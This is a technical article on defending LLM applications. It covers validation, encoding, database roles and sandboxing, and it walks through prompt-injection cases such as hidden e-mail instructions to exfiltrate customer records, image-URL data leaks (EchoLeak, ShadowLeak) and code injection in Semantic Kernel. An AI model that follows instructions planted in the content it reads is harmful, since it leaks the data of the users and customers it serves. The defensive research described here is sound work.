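# Securing applications against unsafe language-model output: validation, sandboxing, authorisation and rate limits

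## How a model's text becomes an action, and how an attacker can steer it

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It computes how likely each possible next token is from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In a chat window, a person reads the result and decides what to do about it. Developers now also connect models to other software, so that a browser displays the text, a database runs it as a query or a mail server sends it. This creates a security problem because a stranger may have influenced what the model wrote.

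### From prompt to action

Suppose a mail-order company uses an AI assistant to handle customer e-mail. The assistant reads incoming messages, looks up orders in a database, writes and runs short Python programs to draw charts of, for example, late deliveries by region, and sends replies. It is an agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that such agents run. An employee types, for example, "answer this morning's mail". The surrounding program puts that request after the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and passes both to the model. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that the program run a named function with given arguments, such as `read_inbox(date="today")`. The program runs the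 function and appends the result, the text of the e-mails, to the model's input. The model may then return another call, such as `find_orders(customer="ann@example.com")`, and the loop repeats until the work is done.

After a few rounds, the model is working from one long text that contains the developer's rules, the employee's request and several strangers' letters in sequence. Separators mark where each part begins, but they are only more tokens. However, the model cannot open the database or post a letter itself. It can only output a request, which ordinary software then carries out or rejects. A check at that point is an external control, meaning that software outside the model enforces it, so it holds regardless of what the model has read.

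The component that receives and interprets the text is called a sink. Tool calls lead to fairly narrow sinks, since the developer chose the functions and a program can inspect each argument. The sink for generated code is broader, because the interpreter runs anything the language can express. When the assistant writes a Python script to chart deliveries, that script can also read files or open a network connection unless something stops it.

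### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Suppose one of this morning's e-mails asks about a late parcel and also contains a second paragraph, in white text on a white background, with instructions to look up the fifty most recent orders, put the names and addresses in a table, and send it to an address given below. The employee sees only the question about the parcel, but the model receives both paragraphs.

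A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the application. In the indirect form, the attacker plants them in content, such as a web page, code repository or e-mail, that the model reads while working for somebody else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They found that Bing's chat sidebar, which could read the page open in the browser, followed instructions on the page that a human visitor could not see.

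Indirect prompt injection is the serious threat to the assistant, because it lets the sender of an e-mail use an employee's access to the company's orders database without having an account or permission to use it. Greshake and colleagues compared reading untrusted text to executing arbitrary code, and for a system with tools the risk is roughly that serious.

A model can also act on instructions in the text it processes when nobody is attacking it. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, set up an e-mail client on Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, and told the model to summarise messages and never to act on requests inside them. When a friendly message about a team-building event included a request to send back a confirmation, the model called the function for sending mail.

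### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have met a similar problem before. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and a careless program builds its queries by pasting a visitor's input into a template:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '[input]'
```

If the visitor types `ann@example.com`, the database returns Ann's orders. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the opening quotation mark closes the string early and the rest becomes part of the command:

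```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

One equals one in every row, so the database returns everybody's orders. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a placeholder, `WHERE email = ?`, and supplies the input separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it inserts the input, so the input cannot change that structure. The database then treats the odd string as an e-mail address, which matches no customer.

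*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows (data that overruns into memory that controls the program) and cross-site scripting (scripts planted in web pages that other people open). In all four, an attacker's data ends up where the machine expects commands, but only prompt injection has no structural fix so far. According to Narisetty and colleagues, this is because a parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, while ordinary language has no such grammar and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they occur.

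In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against relying on the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that it leads security people to misjudge the problem. A database engine handles commands and values differently by design, but in a model there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to prioritise its instructions, but he argues that these techniques only add a distinction that the underlying system lacks. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

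He suggests replacing it with another old idea, the confused deputy, which is a component with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into acting for them. The assistant fits this description well because it may query orders and send mail, while the attacker may not query orders and uses the hidden paragraph to make the assistant do so. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC argues that a model is "inherently confusable", so some risk remains after every repair. A language model may therefore be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

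He advises assuming that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to the tools, and building deterministic safeguards around those tools. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, the assistant can look up only Ann's orders while it reads her e-mail. This is workable for answering Ann, but much less so for the charts, which draw on everyone's orders.

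### Measuring the missing boundary

Whether models really lack a boundary between instructions and data is something one can test. Zverev and colleagues treat a model *g* as taking two inputs, an instruction *s* and some data *d*, and add a probe *x*, a small extra request. Their separation score is the expected difference between the outputs when the probe sits in the data and when it sits in the instruction:

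sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

Here D is some measure of distance between output distributions, and + joins two texts. A model that concatenated its two inputs would score zero.

Nobody can compute this directly for a commercial model, so the test uses a proxy. One item asks for the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the passage ends with a probe, which is a request to say what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model answered the probe when it should have analysed it. The test also tries each probe in the instruction. Among the cases where the telltale word appears with the probe in the instruction, the measured score is the share in which the word is absent with the probe in the data.

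Nine models from 2024 and earlier scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 items, with GPT-4 at 20.8%. These results are a little unfair, because the test put instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's turn, and developers train models to answer users. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though the model still carried out hundreds of the probes and had also helped to write the test items. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they then answered only 50.0% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%.

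Newer models still lack a boundary between instructions and data. In *Meta-SecAlign*, since extended to later models, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) ran the same test items but presented each probe in six ways and counted a failure if any of the six worked. GPT-5 followed the injected request in 52.6% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 74.6%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 2024 figures, because each probe had six chances to succeed instead of one.

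Changing the model's architecture helps somewhat. An ordinary model turns a given token into the same vector whether it appears in an instruction or in untrusted data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotated the vectors of data tokens so that they differed from those of instruction tokens from the first layer onward. Separation between instructions and data rose by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. The average success rate of one set of indirect injections fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, which is still far less protection than placeholders give SQL queries.

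In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove that a model cannot fully separate instructions from data. They consider an observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV runs from 0, when the two kinds of representation are distributed identically, to 1, when they never overlap. Any overlap therefore means some error. The formula is standard, but the preprint assumes, and does not prove, that there is overlap in the later internal states, on which a model's decisions depend. The result also rules out only perfect prevention, so failures could still be very rare. It does not apply to external policy engines, which decide on a tool call outside the model.

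### Broken output and well-formed output

An injection can cause harm in two ways. The first is through output that exploits the component receiving it. A script in a reply can run in the browser of the employee who previews it, or a quotation mark can allow SQL injection because the developer inserted the model's text directly into a query. The existing fixes work as well as before, since a parameterised query treats a value the same way whether a person or a model supplied it.

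But the output can also be well formed and still do what the attacker wants. `find_orders(customer="bob@example.com")` is a valid call with a real address in it. The query is parameterised, the database answers correctly, and Bob's orders are e-mailed to someone else without any component malfunctioning. Narisetty and colleagues have this case in mind when they call prompt injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem".

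A model's output can follow the required format and still be false. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models that generate compliance documents. Injections against GPT-4o broke the required format in 46% of trials and falsified the content in 100%, so a format check would have been a poor guide to whether its documents were true. GPT-4o is now an old model, and injections against Claude Sonnet 5 broke the format in 1% of trials. Well-formed output can also do harm without involving a tool or exceeding any permission, as when a hidden paragraph makes an assistant summarise a furious complaint as a compliment.

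### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers report results for most published defences on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying the bill in a certain file. It pairs each task with every attacker's goal for the same environment, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, which gives 629 security test cases (949 in the current version). The attacker's text appears where a stranger could plausibly have put it, in the body of an e-mail or on a web page.

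After each run, fixed code checks the state of the simulated world, for example whether money was transferred or an e-mail was sent. Using another model as judge would be risky, since an injection might steer the judge too. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved, even if the agent also finishes the user's task. The benchmark separately records how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

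A model can have a low attack success rate without being secure. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models were often harder to attack, apparently because they failed at the attacker's task as they did at other tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark therefore also runs each attacker's goal as if the user had requested it, to see whether the agent can do it at all. Average rates also hide differences between tasks. Against GPT-4o, the same attack worked in 92% of the Slack cases but never for one of the travel goals. The benchmark also counts a false summary only if a test case checks for it.

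The number of attempts matters most. With one fixed wording of the attack, Chen and colleagues measured success rates of 0.2% against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro, though both models followed harmless stray requests more than half the time. In *SecPO* (2026), an automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo cases, and succeeded in 11.3% of the cases against GPT-5.5 and 90.0% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median successful attack took 29 queries against each model, and someone who can send the company one e-mail can usually send thirty. The two papers tested different models, so their results are only loosely comparable.

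### Where the dependable defence might lie

Engineers and researchers disagree about what to rely on.

- One view is that ordinary application security does most of the work if developers apply it strictly, treating whatever the model writes as input from a hostile stranger, running its code in a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach) and capping how much it can do.
- Another puts authority first: steering the model gains an attacker little if every tool call has to pass a reference monitor, a small mechanism outside the model that permits only what the current task needs.
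- A third holds that permission should depend on where the data in a call came from, because the same tool with the same rights can serve the customer or the attacker.
- The last accepts external controls but doubts that they can cover false summaries and misused legitimate tools, and so relies also on human approval and on in-band defences, which work on the model or its input text.

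## Treating model output as untrusted input: validation and encoding

Web developers have long had to distrust what visitors type into forms, and the first view extends that distrust to model output. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* is a standard statement of this view. It is the fifth entry in a list of ten risks for applications that use language models, published by OWASP, a non-profit that offers free guidance on application security.

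OWASP defines the flaw as insufficient "validation, sanitization, and handling" of a model's output before it reaches other components. Whoever controls the prompt can influence the output, so an application that passes the output on unchecked gives that person indirect access to the functions behind it. OWASP therefore advises developers to treat the model "as any other user". They should validate its output by rejecting any value that doesn't have the expected form. They should also encode it by rewriting special characters so that the receiving component handles them as text and not as commands.

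The main argument for putting the defence at the sink is that the flaw is usually there already. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines eight classic web vulnerabilities and concludes that the model seldom creates the weakness, but carries an attacker's influence to a component that trusts its input too much. Five of the eight types have documented cases, and the paper constructs the other three by analogy. If its conclusion is right, a developer does not have to recognise an injection to protect against it, because correct encoding makes a script harmless whatever its source.

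In OWASP's newer list, published on 3 August 2026, output handling fell from fifth place to tenth. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), a vote among practitioners determined 75% of the ranking and a set of 6,639 real incidents the other 25%. Ranks are relative, so output handling may have fallen without the risk shrinking. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, attributes the fall to other risks on the list becoming more urgent, and notes that the entry now also covers terminals and programs that fetch remote content automatically. Another vendor, Respan (2026), says the additions also include insecure code from coding assistants. The project's leads ask developers to stop trying to build "a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that a fooled model breaks nothing important.

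### Web pages and terminals

An employee at the mail-order company previews the assistant's replies in a browser. If the model writes `<b>Sorry</b>` and the application inserts that into the page without encoding it, the browser treats the tags as markup. A script inserted the same way would run in the employee's session. HTML encoding replaces `<` with `&lt;`, so the browser displays the tags as text and doesn't run the script.

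The right encoding depends on where the text ends up, so OWASP asks for context-aware encoding. Inside an HTML attribute, quotation marks need encoding because they could end the attribute early. Text inside a JavaScript string needs JavaScript encoding, not HTML encoding. In a link, the application also has to check how the address begins, because a browser runs an address that starts with `javascript:` as code. Most web templates encode for HTML by default, but a developer may switch that off to make the model's bold type and bullet points appear.

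Formatted text needs a sanitiser, a library that parses the HTML and removes any tag or attribute not on a short list of permitted ones. For customer replies, the application could allow only paragraphs, emphasis, lists and `https` links. Models usually write formatting in Markdown, which the application converts to HTML. The sanitiser has to run after this step, because converting creates new tags. Some Markdown converters also let raw HTML through by default, as cloudstreet-dev warns in an online handbook.

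A Content Security Policy (CSP) gives a second layer. It is a header that the server sends with the page, telling the browser where the page may load things from:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'none'; script-src 'self'; style-src 'self'; img-src 'self'
```

Here `'self'` means the company's own site. The browser then refuses scripts from elsewhere and scripts written directly into the page, so a script that the sanitiser misses still does not run.

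Applications have to validate and encode the model's output after it is generated. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration against DeepSeek's chat page in which the prompt contained only an encoded string and a request to decode it. The model decoded it into HTML containing a script, and when the page rendered the answer, the script could read the user's login token. A filter that searched the prompt for tags would have found none, because they appeared only in the model's output.

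Terminals, where programmers often run coding assistants, have a similar weakness. They interpret certain invisible character sequences, called ANSI escape codes, as commands to change colours or move the cursor. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) shows how these codes can hide text from the user by printing it in white on white, while the model still reads it. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* reports that many models can also write these codes themselves. The remedy is to remove control characters other than line breaks and tabs, or to print them in a visible form, before the text reaches the terminal.

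### Shell commands, file paths and web addresses

Suppose the assistant compresses a chart file before mailing it. A careless developer joins the word `gzip` and the model's file name into one string and gives it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. In a shell, characters such as `;` and `|` can start another command, so a file name can contain one. The safer form names the program in advance and passes each argument separately:

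```
subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/gzip", "--keep", "--", filename])
```

No shell interprets the command, so a semicolon is just another character in the file name. The `--` marks the end of gzip's options, so a file name that begins with a hyphen can't change what the program does. Separate arguments work only with a program that does one narrow thing. They protect very little if the model can choose the program, or if the program can itself run code, as the Python interpreter can. An application that must run commands or scripts written by the model needs a sandbox.

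File paths need a check of their own, because `..` in a path means the folder above. A name such as `../../settings.txt` can lead out of the charts folder, and so can a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. The program should first work out where the path really leads and only then compare it with the permitted folder:

```
base = Path("/srv/charts").resolve()
target = (base / filename).resolve()
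if not target.is_relative_to(base):
    raise ValueError("outside the charts folder")
```

Searching the name for `..` would miss a symbolic link. Checking that the resolved path begins with the characters `/srv/charts` would accept `/srv/charts-private`. The program can often avoid the problem by choosing the file name itself, since few tasks need the model to pick one.

Web addresses are riskier when the company's server fetches them than when a visitor does. The server sits inside the company's network and can often reach machines that outsiders cannot, such as an internal administration page or the cloud service that issues the server's passwords. Getting a server to make such a request is called server-side request forgery. If the assistant needs only parcel tracking pages, a short list of destinations is enough:

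```
parts = urlsplit(url)
if parts.scheme != "https" or parts.hostname != "track.parcels.example":
    raise ValueError("destination not permitted")
```

The comparison has to be exact, because `track.parcels.example.attacker.example` contains the permitted name but belongs to somebody else. The program also has to repeat the check on every redirect, or turn redirects off. In a stricter design, the program takes only a parcel number from the model and builds the address itself.

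Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this kind of attack on TicketOracle, a small web application they built that includes a tool for making web requests. Across five scenarios, susceptibility varied substantially among the seven models they tested. They take this to mean that the weakness lies in the application, while the model affects how often an attack succeeds. Switching to a more resistant model would therefore make attacks less likely to succeed, whereas the destination check works equally well with all seven.

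### Structured data

Tool calls usually arrive as JSON, a text format for named values, and a program can compare them with a schema, a formal description of which fields may appear and what they may contain. Suppose the company also lets the assistant issue small refunds. A useful schema restricts the values as well as the types:

```
{ "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id":     { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$" },
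    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 5000 },
    "reason":       { "enum": ["late", "damaged", "lost"] } },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false }
```

Without the maximum, a refund of a million euros would pass validation as an integer. The last line rejects fields the developer did not expect, such as a bank account number that a later program might act on.

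Some checks need the company's own records. The schema can cap a refund at fifty euros, but the program has to look up the order to check whether the customer paid only twelve and whether an earlier refund has already gone out. Some model providers offer to make the output fit a given schema. This saves retries, but it controls only the form of the answer, so the server should still check the values before it acts.

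Rejecting a value that fails validation is safer than repairing it, because deleting a forbidden word from the middle of a string can join the remaining pieces into the same word.

### Queries that the model writes itself

For a function like `find_orders`, a parameterised query is enough, because the developer wrote the command and the model supplies one value. The charts are harder to secure because the model may write the entire SQL query. If an employee asks for late deliveries by region since March, for example, the model may choose the tables, columns and conditions. Parameters could keep the date separate from the command, but the model would still have written the command itself.

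OWASP advises parameterised queries for all database operations that involve model output, but these are not enough when the model writes the query itself. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chat feature to delete every table, the model writes the query, and the database runs it. Parameterisation does not prevent this because the query is a valid command with no injected SQL, which the application should not have allowed.

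Pedro and colleagues studied such applications in 2023. As Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe the work, a chatbot used LangChain, a framework for connecting models to other software, to turn questions into SQL for a PostgreSQL database. The framework extracted the query from the model's answer and ran it through an account that could read every table and execute any type of statement. A visitor with no database account could therefore get the whole table of users by asking for it in plain English. Instructions in the prompt against deleting or changing data failed because injected text could override them.

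Since then, tool calls have largely replaced extracting queries from free text, but a tool whose only argument is a string called `query` has the same problem. Protection has to come from several layers around the query.

The first is a parser, which breaks the query down according to SQL's grammar. The program can then require exactly one statement, of type `SELECT`, that uses only listed tables and functions. Searching the text for `DELETE` is a poor substitute because it blocks harmless queries about a column called `deleted_at` and misses other ways to do damage. The program has to check the whole query, not only its first word, because PostgreSQL allows a deletion inside a statement that ends in a `SELECT`. Functions need their own list because some change data or settings when called.

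The second layer is a database account, or role, that can only read. Then the database itself refuses a deletion that the parser missed. For the charts the developer can go further and create a view, a stored query that behaves like a table:

```
CREATE VIEW delivery_stats AS
  SELECT region, promised_on, delivered_on FROM orders;
GRANT SELECT ON delivery_stats TO chart_reader;
```

If `chart_reader` has no other rights, a query for customers' names fails no matter how the model writes it. The view includes everyone's orders, as the charts require, but leaves out the columns an attacker would most want.

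Row-level security handles the opposite case, in which the model needs full details of one customer's orders. The developer attaches a condition to the table, and the database adds it to every query from that role:

```
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::int);
```

The application sets `app.customer_id` before it runs the query, so even `SELECT * FROM orders` returns only that customer's rows. The policy has no effect until the developer enables row-level security on the table. By default it does not apply to the table's owner, so the model's queries must run under a different role. The parser must also reject the PostgreSQL function that changes such settings from within a query, because a generated query could use it to switch to another customer's ID. Giving each customer a separate database role avoids this problem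 but takes more work to manage.

The last layer limits query time and result size. A read-only query can still join a large table to itself several times and occupy the database for an hour. A timeout of a few seconds and a cap on the number of rows prevent this. The application should enforce both from outside the query, for the same reason as with the customer number.

None of these layers stops another attack in Pedro and colleagues' study, because controls on SQL protect the database and this attack exploited how the model read the query results. The attacker stored a record whose text told the model to answer that there were no job postings. When another user later asked for jobs, the query was legitimate and the database returned the right rows, but the model gave the planted answer.

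### How a harmless picture carries data out

Suppose an injection makes the assistant include an image in its reply, with a URL that points to an attacker's server and ends in a customer's name and street. The markup is an ordinary image tag with no script, so a sanitiser that permits images leaves it in, and correct encoding does not change where the URL points. When the employee opens the preview, the browser requests the image and sends the whole URL to the server. The attacker can then read the customer's details in the server's log, even though nobody clicked anything.

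A link can carry the same data, but the user normally has to click it. Chat programs that fetch link previews send the data without a click. The cloudstreet-dev handbook adds that some tools for exporting conversations as PDFs load remote content while building the file, so the leak can happen long after the conversation.

Blocking remote loads stops this, because the data leaves only when a request is sent. The CSP shown earlier does so for images in a web page, since `img-src 'self'` makes the browser refuse pictures from other sites. It does not cover clicks on links, and a PDF exporter or a customer's mail program may ignore it. Removing remote images from the model's output before any program renders it is therefore more dependable. If replies need pictures, the model can name one of the company's stored images by number and the application can insert it. For links, the application can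 permit only known sites, or show the full address and ask before opening it. Fetching pictures through the company's own server hides the employee's network address but does not stop the leak, because that server still sends the full picture address to the stranger.

Researchers at Aim Security found such a leak, which they called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's mail and documents. An outsider sent one e-mail with hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved that e-mail while answering an employee's question, the instructions made it collect other internal data and place it in the address of an image. The employee did not have to open the e-mail or click on anything.

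*EchoLeak* (2025) explains how each of Microsoft's three defences failed. A classifier for detecting prompt injections missed the one in the e-mail. Copilot removed links to outside sites but missed those written in a less common Markdown syntax. The content security policy restricted where images could come from, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The browser therefore contacted only a permitted site, and the Teams service passed the data on.

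The first of these failures was in detection, but ordinary care in output handling could have prevented the other two. A sanitiser that works on the finished HTML would not depend on how the model wrote the link. A list of permitted destinations should leave out any service that forwards requests, because such a service can send data to destinations that are not on the list. Removing remote images altogether would have blocked this route even with the classifier defeated and the Teams service still on the list.

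Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it in June 2025 and reported no known attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to Gmail. The attacker hid instructions in an e-mail for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing them, and the researchers reported that this worked in every test. Because the request came from the provider's servers, not the user's browser, blocking images in the browser would not have stopped the leak, and the user's company might have had no record of it. Limiting the agent to a list of permitted sites would have helped, but would have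 made it much less useful for research.

### Code evaluation and file writes inside frameworks

A developer can check every sink in an application and still miss those inside the libraries it uses. In 2023, Tong Liu and colleagues searched for these with a tool called LLMSmith. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the tool analysed the source code of frameworks to find routes from a user's input, through the model, to functions that execute code, and then tried prompts that exploited those routes. It found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and 11 of the vulnerabilities received entries in the public CVE register of known flaws. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) reports only 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, probably from an earlier version of the same work. It also reports that 17 of 51 applications tested were vulnerable, 16 of them to remote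 code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the server.

Developers have since learned to expect this danger, but it persists. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. In both, a parameter that the model filled in reached a powerful function.

The first was in a search feature. Microsoft's researchers built a hotel finder whose model passed a city name to a search function. The framework pasted that name into a line of Python code and evaluated it to filter the hotels. A crafted city name could therefore inject code, much as a crafted e-mail address can inject SQL into a carelessly written query. A schema that required a string would have accepted the crafted name.

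The framework's developers had already added a check that parsed the code, rejected a list of dangerous names and removed Python's built-in functions. The researchers got past it because Python offers many routes to the same function and the list did not cover them all. The repaired version relies mainly on an allowlist, which permits comparisons, simple logic, arithmetic, fixed values and a few safe functions, and rejects almost everything else. For a search by city, a simpler design would compare each hotel's city with the given name in code written beforehand. The name would then remain a value, as it does in a parameterised query, and would never be evaluated as code.

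The second flaw involved copying files between the computer running the agent and an isolated cloud environment where Semantic Kernel could run Python. A developer had mistakenly marked the helper function that copied files to the computer as a tool the model could call. Nothing checked the destination path, so the model could choose where on the computer a file went, including the folder of programs that Windows starts when a user signs in. A similar function could copy private files, such as login keys, from the computer into the isolated environment.

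Microsoft removed the copying helper from the model's tools, which was enough to stop the attack. It also added a check that resolves the path and compares it with a list of permitted folders. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes the search flaw, and version 1.71.0 of the .NET package fixes the file flaw. Microsoft advises developers to treat every parameter the model can influence as input from an attacker.

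The two flaws suggest that the dangerous step has become harder to spot since 2023. Running a script from a model is obviously risky, but a developer who adds a hotel search has little reason to suspect that a city name will be run as code. Developers therefore have to check both a tool's arguments and what the tool does with them.

### A valid address can belong to the attacker

Even with all these controls, the assistant can follow the instructions in the hidden paragraph and call `send_mail` with a well-formed address and a neatly formatted table of fifty customers, and the call will pass every check.

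A stricter format would not help, because the attacker's address looks like any customer's. Nor would requiring that replies go only to the person who wrote in, because that person is the attacker. The company would have to check whether this recipient is allowed to have these fifty records, which it cannot determine from the text of the call.

OWASP's advice to treat the model as any other user is incomplete, because the developer still has to decide whose permissions apply to each call. An ordinary user's account determines what that user may see, but the assistant is a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer permissions can trick into misusing its own.

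## Running generated code as if it were hostile: sandboxing

The assistant's chart scripts are harder to check than an order number or a web address. A script can assemble names while it runs or download the rest of its code later, so reading it may not reveal what it does, and no general procedure can determine everything a program will do from its text. Semantic Kernel's list of dangerous names failed to secure even the single line of Python in its hotel search. The alternative is to assume that generated code is hostile and restrict what it can reach, so that nobody has to decide whether it is safe by reading it.

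The clearest statement of this view is *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (January 2026), by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The guidance makes three controls mandatory for coding agents. The agent may connect only to known destinations, because an attacker could use any other connection to steal data or control the machine remotely. It may not write files outside its workspace, the folder that holds the current task. It also may not change configuration files anywhere, even inside the workspace, because other programs run the commands in them.

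NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits. An application can inspect the command `python chart.py` before it starts, but once Python is running, the script can start other programs without going through the application. Attackers often reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one in this way. The operating system handles file access and network connections for every process in the sandbox, so its limits also apply to any program the script starts.

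NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) reports on the same team's six months of attacking agents. The team found that lists of permitted commands and second models that review commands gave only limited protection. A coding agent needs `pytest`, which runs a project's tests, and `npm install`, which installs packages, so a reviewing model tends to accept both. But both also run whatever code an attacker has put into the tests or the package. The report gives no success rates and recommends an NVIDIA sandbox among others, so it is weak evidence about how often each defence fails. The risk from `pytest` doesn't depend on those rates, because a test runner has to run the tests.

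The January guidance does not cover false output and leaves users to deal with it. Even in a flawless sandbox, a script can draw a chart with the wrong numbers.

### What each method shares with the host

Programs reach files, memory and devices through the kernel, the core of the operating system. A request to the kernel is called a system call. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much direct access they give hostile code to the kernel of the host, the computer that runs the sandbox.

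The lightest method runs the code as an ordinary process and uses the host's kernel to restrict what it can see and do. On Linux, namespaces give a process its own view of process numbers, users and network connections. A seccomp filter limits which system calls it may make, and Landlock limits which files it may open. On macOS, Seatbelt enforces a profile of permitted operations. Because no second operating system has to start, this method suits an agent that runs hundreds of short commands on a programmer's laptop.

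A Linux container combines namespaces and seccomp with a separate file tree and with control groups, which cap processor time and memory, but it still uses the host's kernel. A stricter seccomp filter exposes less of the kernel to attackers but stops more programs from working. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report in *Firecracker* that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224. A filter for arbitrary generated code has to allow closer to 224, because nobody knows in advance which calls the code will make.

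gVisor, an open-source project that Google started, puts another kernel in between. Its central component, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that reimplements Linux system calls in Go, a language that rules out most memory errors. Sandboxed code talks to the Sentry, and the Sentry makes a restricted set of calls to the host. If the Sentry lacks a Linux feature, sandboxed programs can't use it.

A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel, and the processor's hardware helps isolate it from the host. Amazon's Firecracker program runs very small virtual machines, called micro virtual machines. It leaves out most of the devices that such programs usually emulate, and has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a general-purpose equivalent. Agache and colleagues also confine the Firecracker process itself with namespaces and a filter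 that permits 24 system calls, in case an attacker breaks out of the guest.

WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that browsers and some server programs can run. It has no instruction for calling the operating system. A WebAssembly module has its own block of memory and can call only the outside functions that the surrounding program passes to it, so it can't open files unless the program passes it a function for that. The module shares a process with the runtime that executes it, so a bug in the runtime can let the module escape the sandbox. A function that grants too much access can do the same. Developers also have to compile everything for WebAssembly, including the Python interpreter and any chart library with parts written in C. Amazon rejected the broader approach of isolating code with a language runtime because its customers run arbitrary Linux programs.

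### One system call in three sandboxes

Suppose the chart script opens its data file, `/in/deliveries.csv`. Python asks for the file with a system call named `openat`.

When a hostile script in a container makes a call to open a file, the call goes to the host's kernel. The seccomp filter examines the call's number and numeric arguments and allows it, because hardly any program works without opening files. The filter can't check the path, because the call passes only the path's address in memory. The kernel then looks up the path in the container's file tree, checks permissions and returns a handle to the file. It does this with arguments that the script chose, so a bug in the kernel's code can give the script control of the host.

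When a sandboxed script makes a system call in gVisor, the host's kernel stops the call before carrying it out. With systrap, the default method, the kernel sends a signal to the thread that made the call, and the thread hands control to gVisor, according to the *Platform Guide*. If the call is to open a file, gVisor's own kernel, the Sentry, looks up the path in its tables. The Sentry can't open host files, so it passes the request to a companion process, the Gofer, which has slightly more privileges and exposes only the folders in the sandbox's configuration. Many calls need nothing further from the host. For example, when a script asks for its own process number, the Sentry answers from its own list of processes without making a system call to the host, according to gVisor's documentation. The processes on that list are not host processes, so they don't appear when an operator lists what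 is running on the host.

In Firecracker, the call goes to the guest kernel, which looks for the file on a virtual disk. If the data is not yet in memory, the guest requests blocks of that disk by number. The Firecracker process on the host reads the blocks from a disk image and returns them, so the host never handles the file's name. A bug in how Linux looks up paths would give the script control of only the guest. To reach the host, the script would need a second bug, in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines.

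### Start-up time and overhead

A conventional virtual machine takes seconds to start. Agache and colleagues report that Firecracker starts running the application's code in less than 125 milliseconds and that one host can create up to 150 machines a second. Each machine needs about 3 MB of memory beyond what the guest uses, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. These figures depend on a stripped-down guest kernel, since the standard Ubuntu kernel added 900 milliseconds to the start. Amazon hides even the short delay by starting a few machines in advance.

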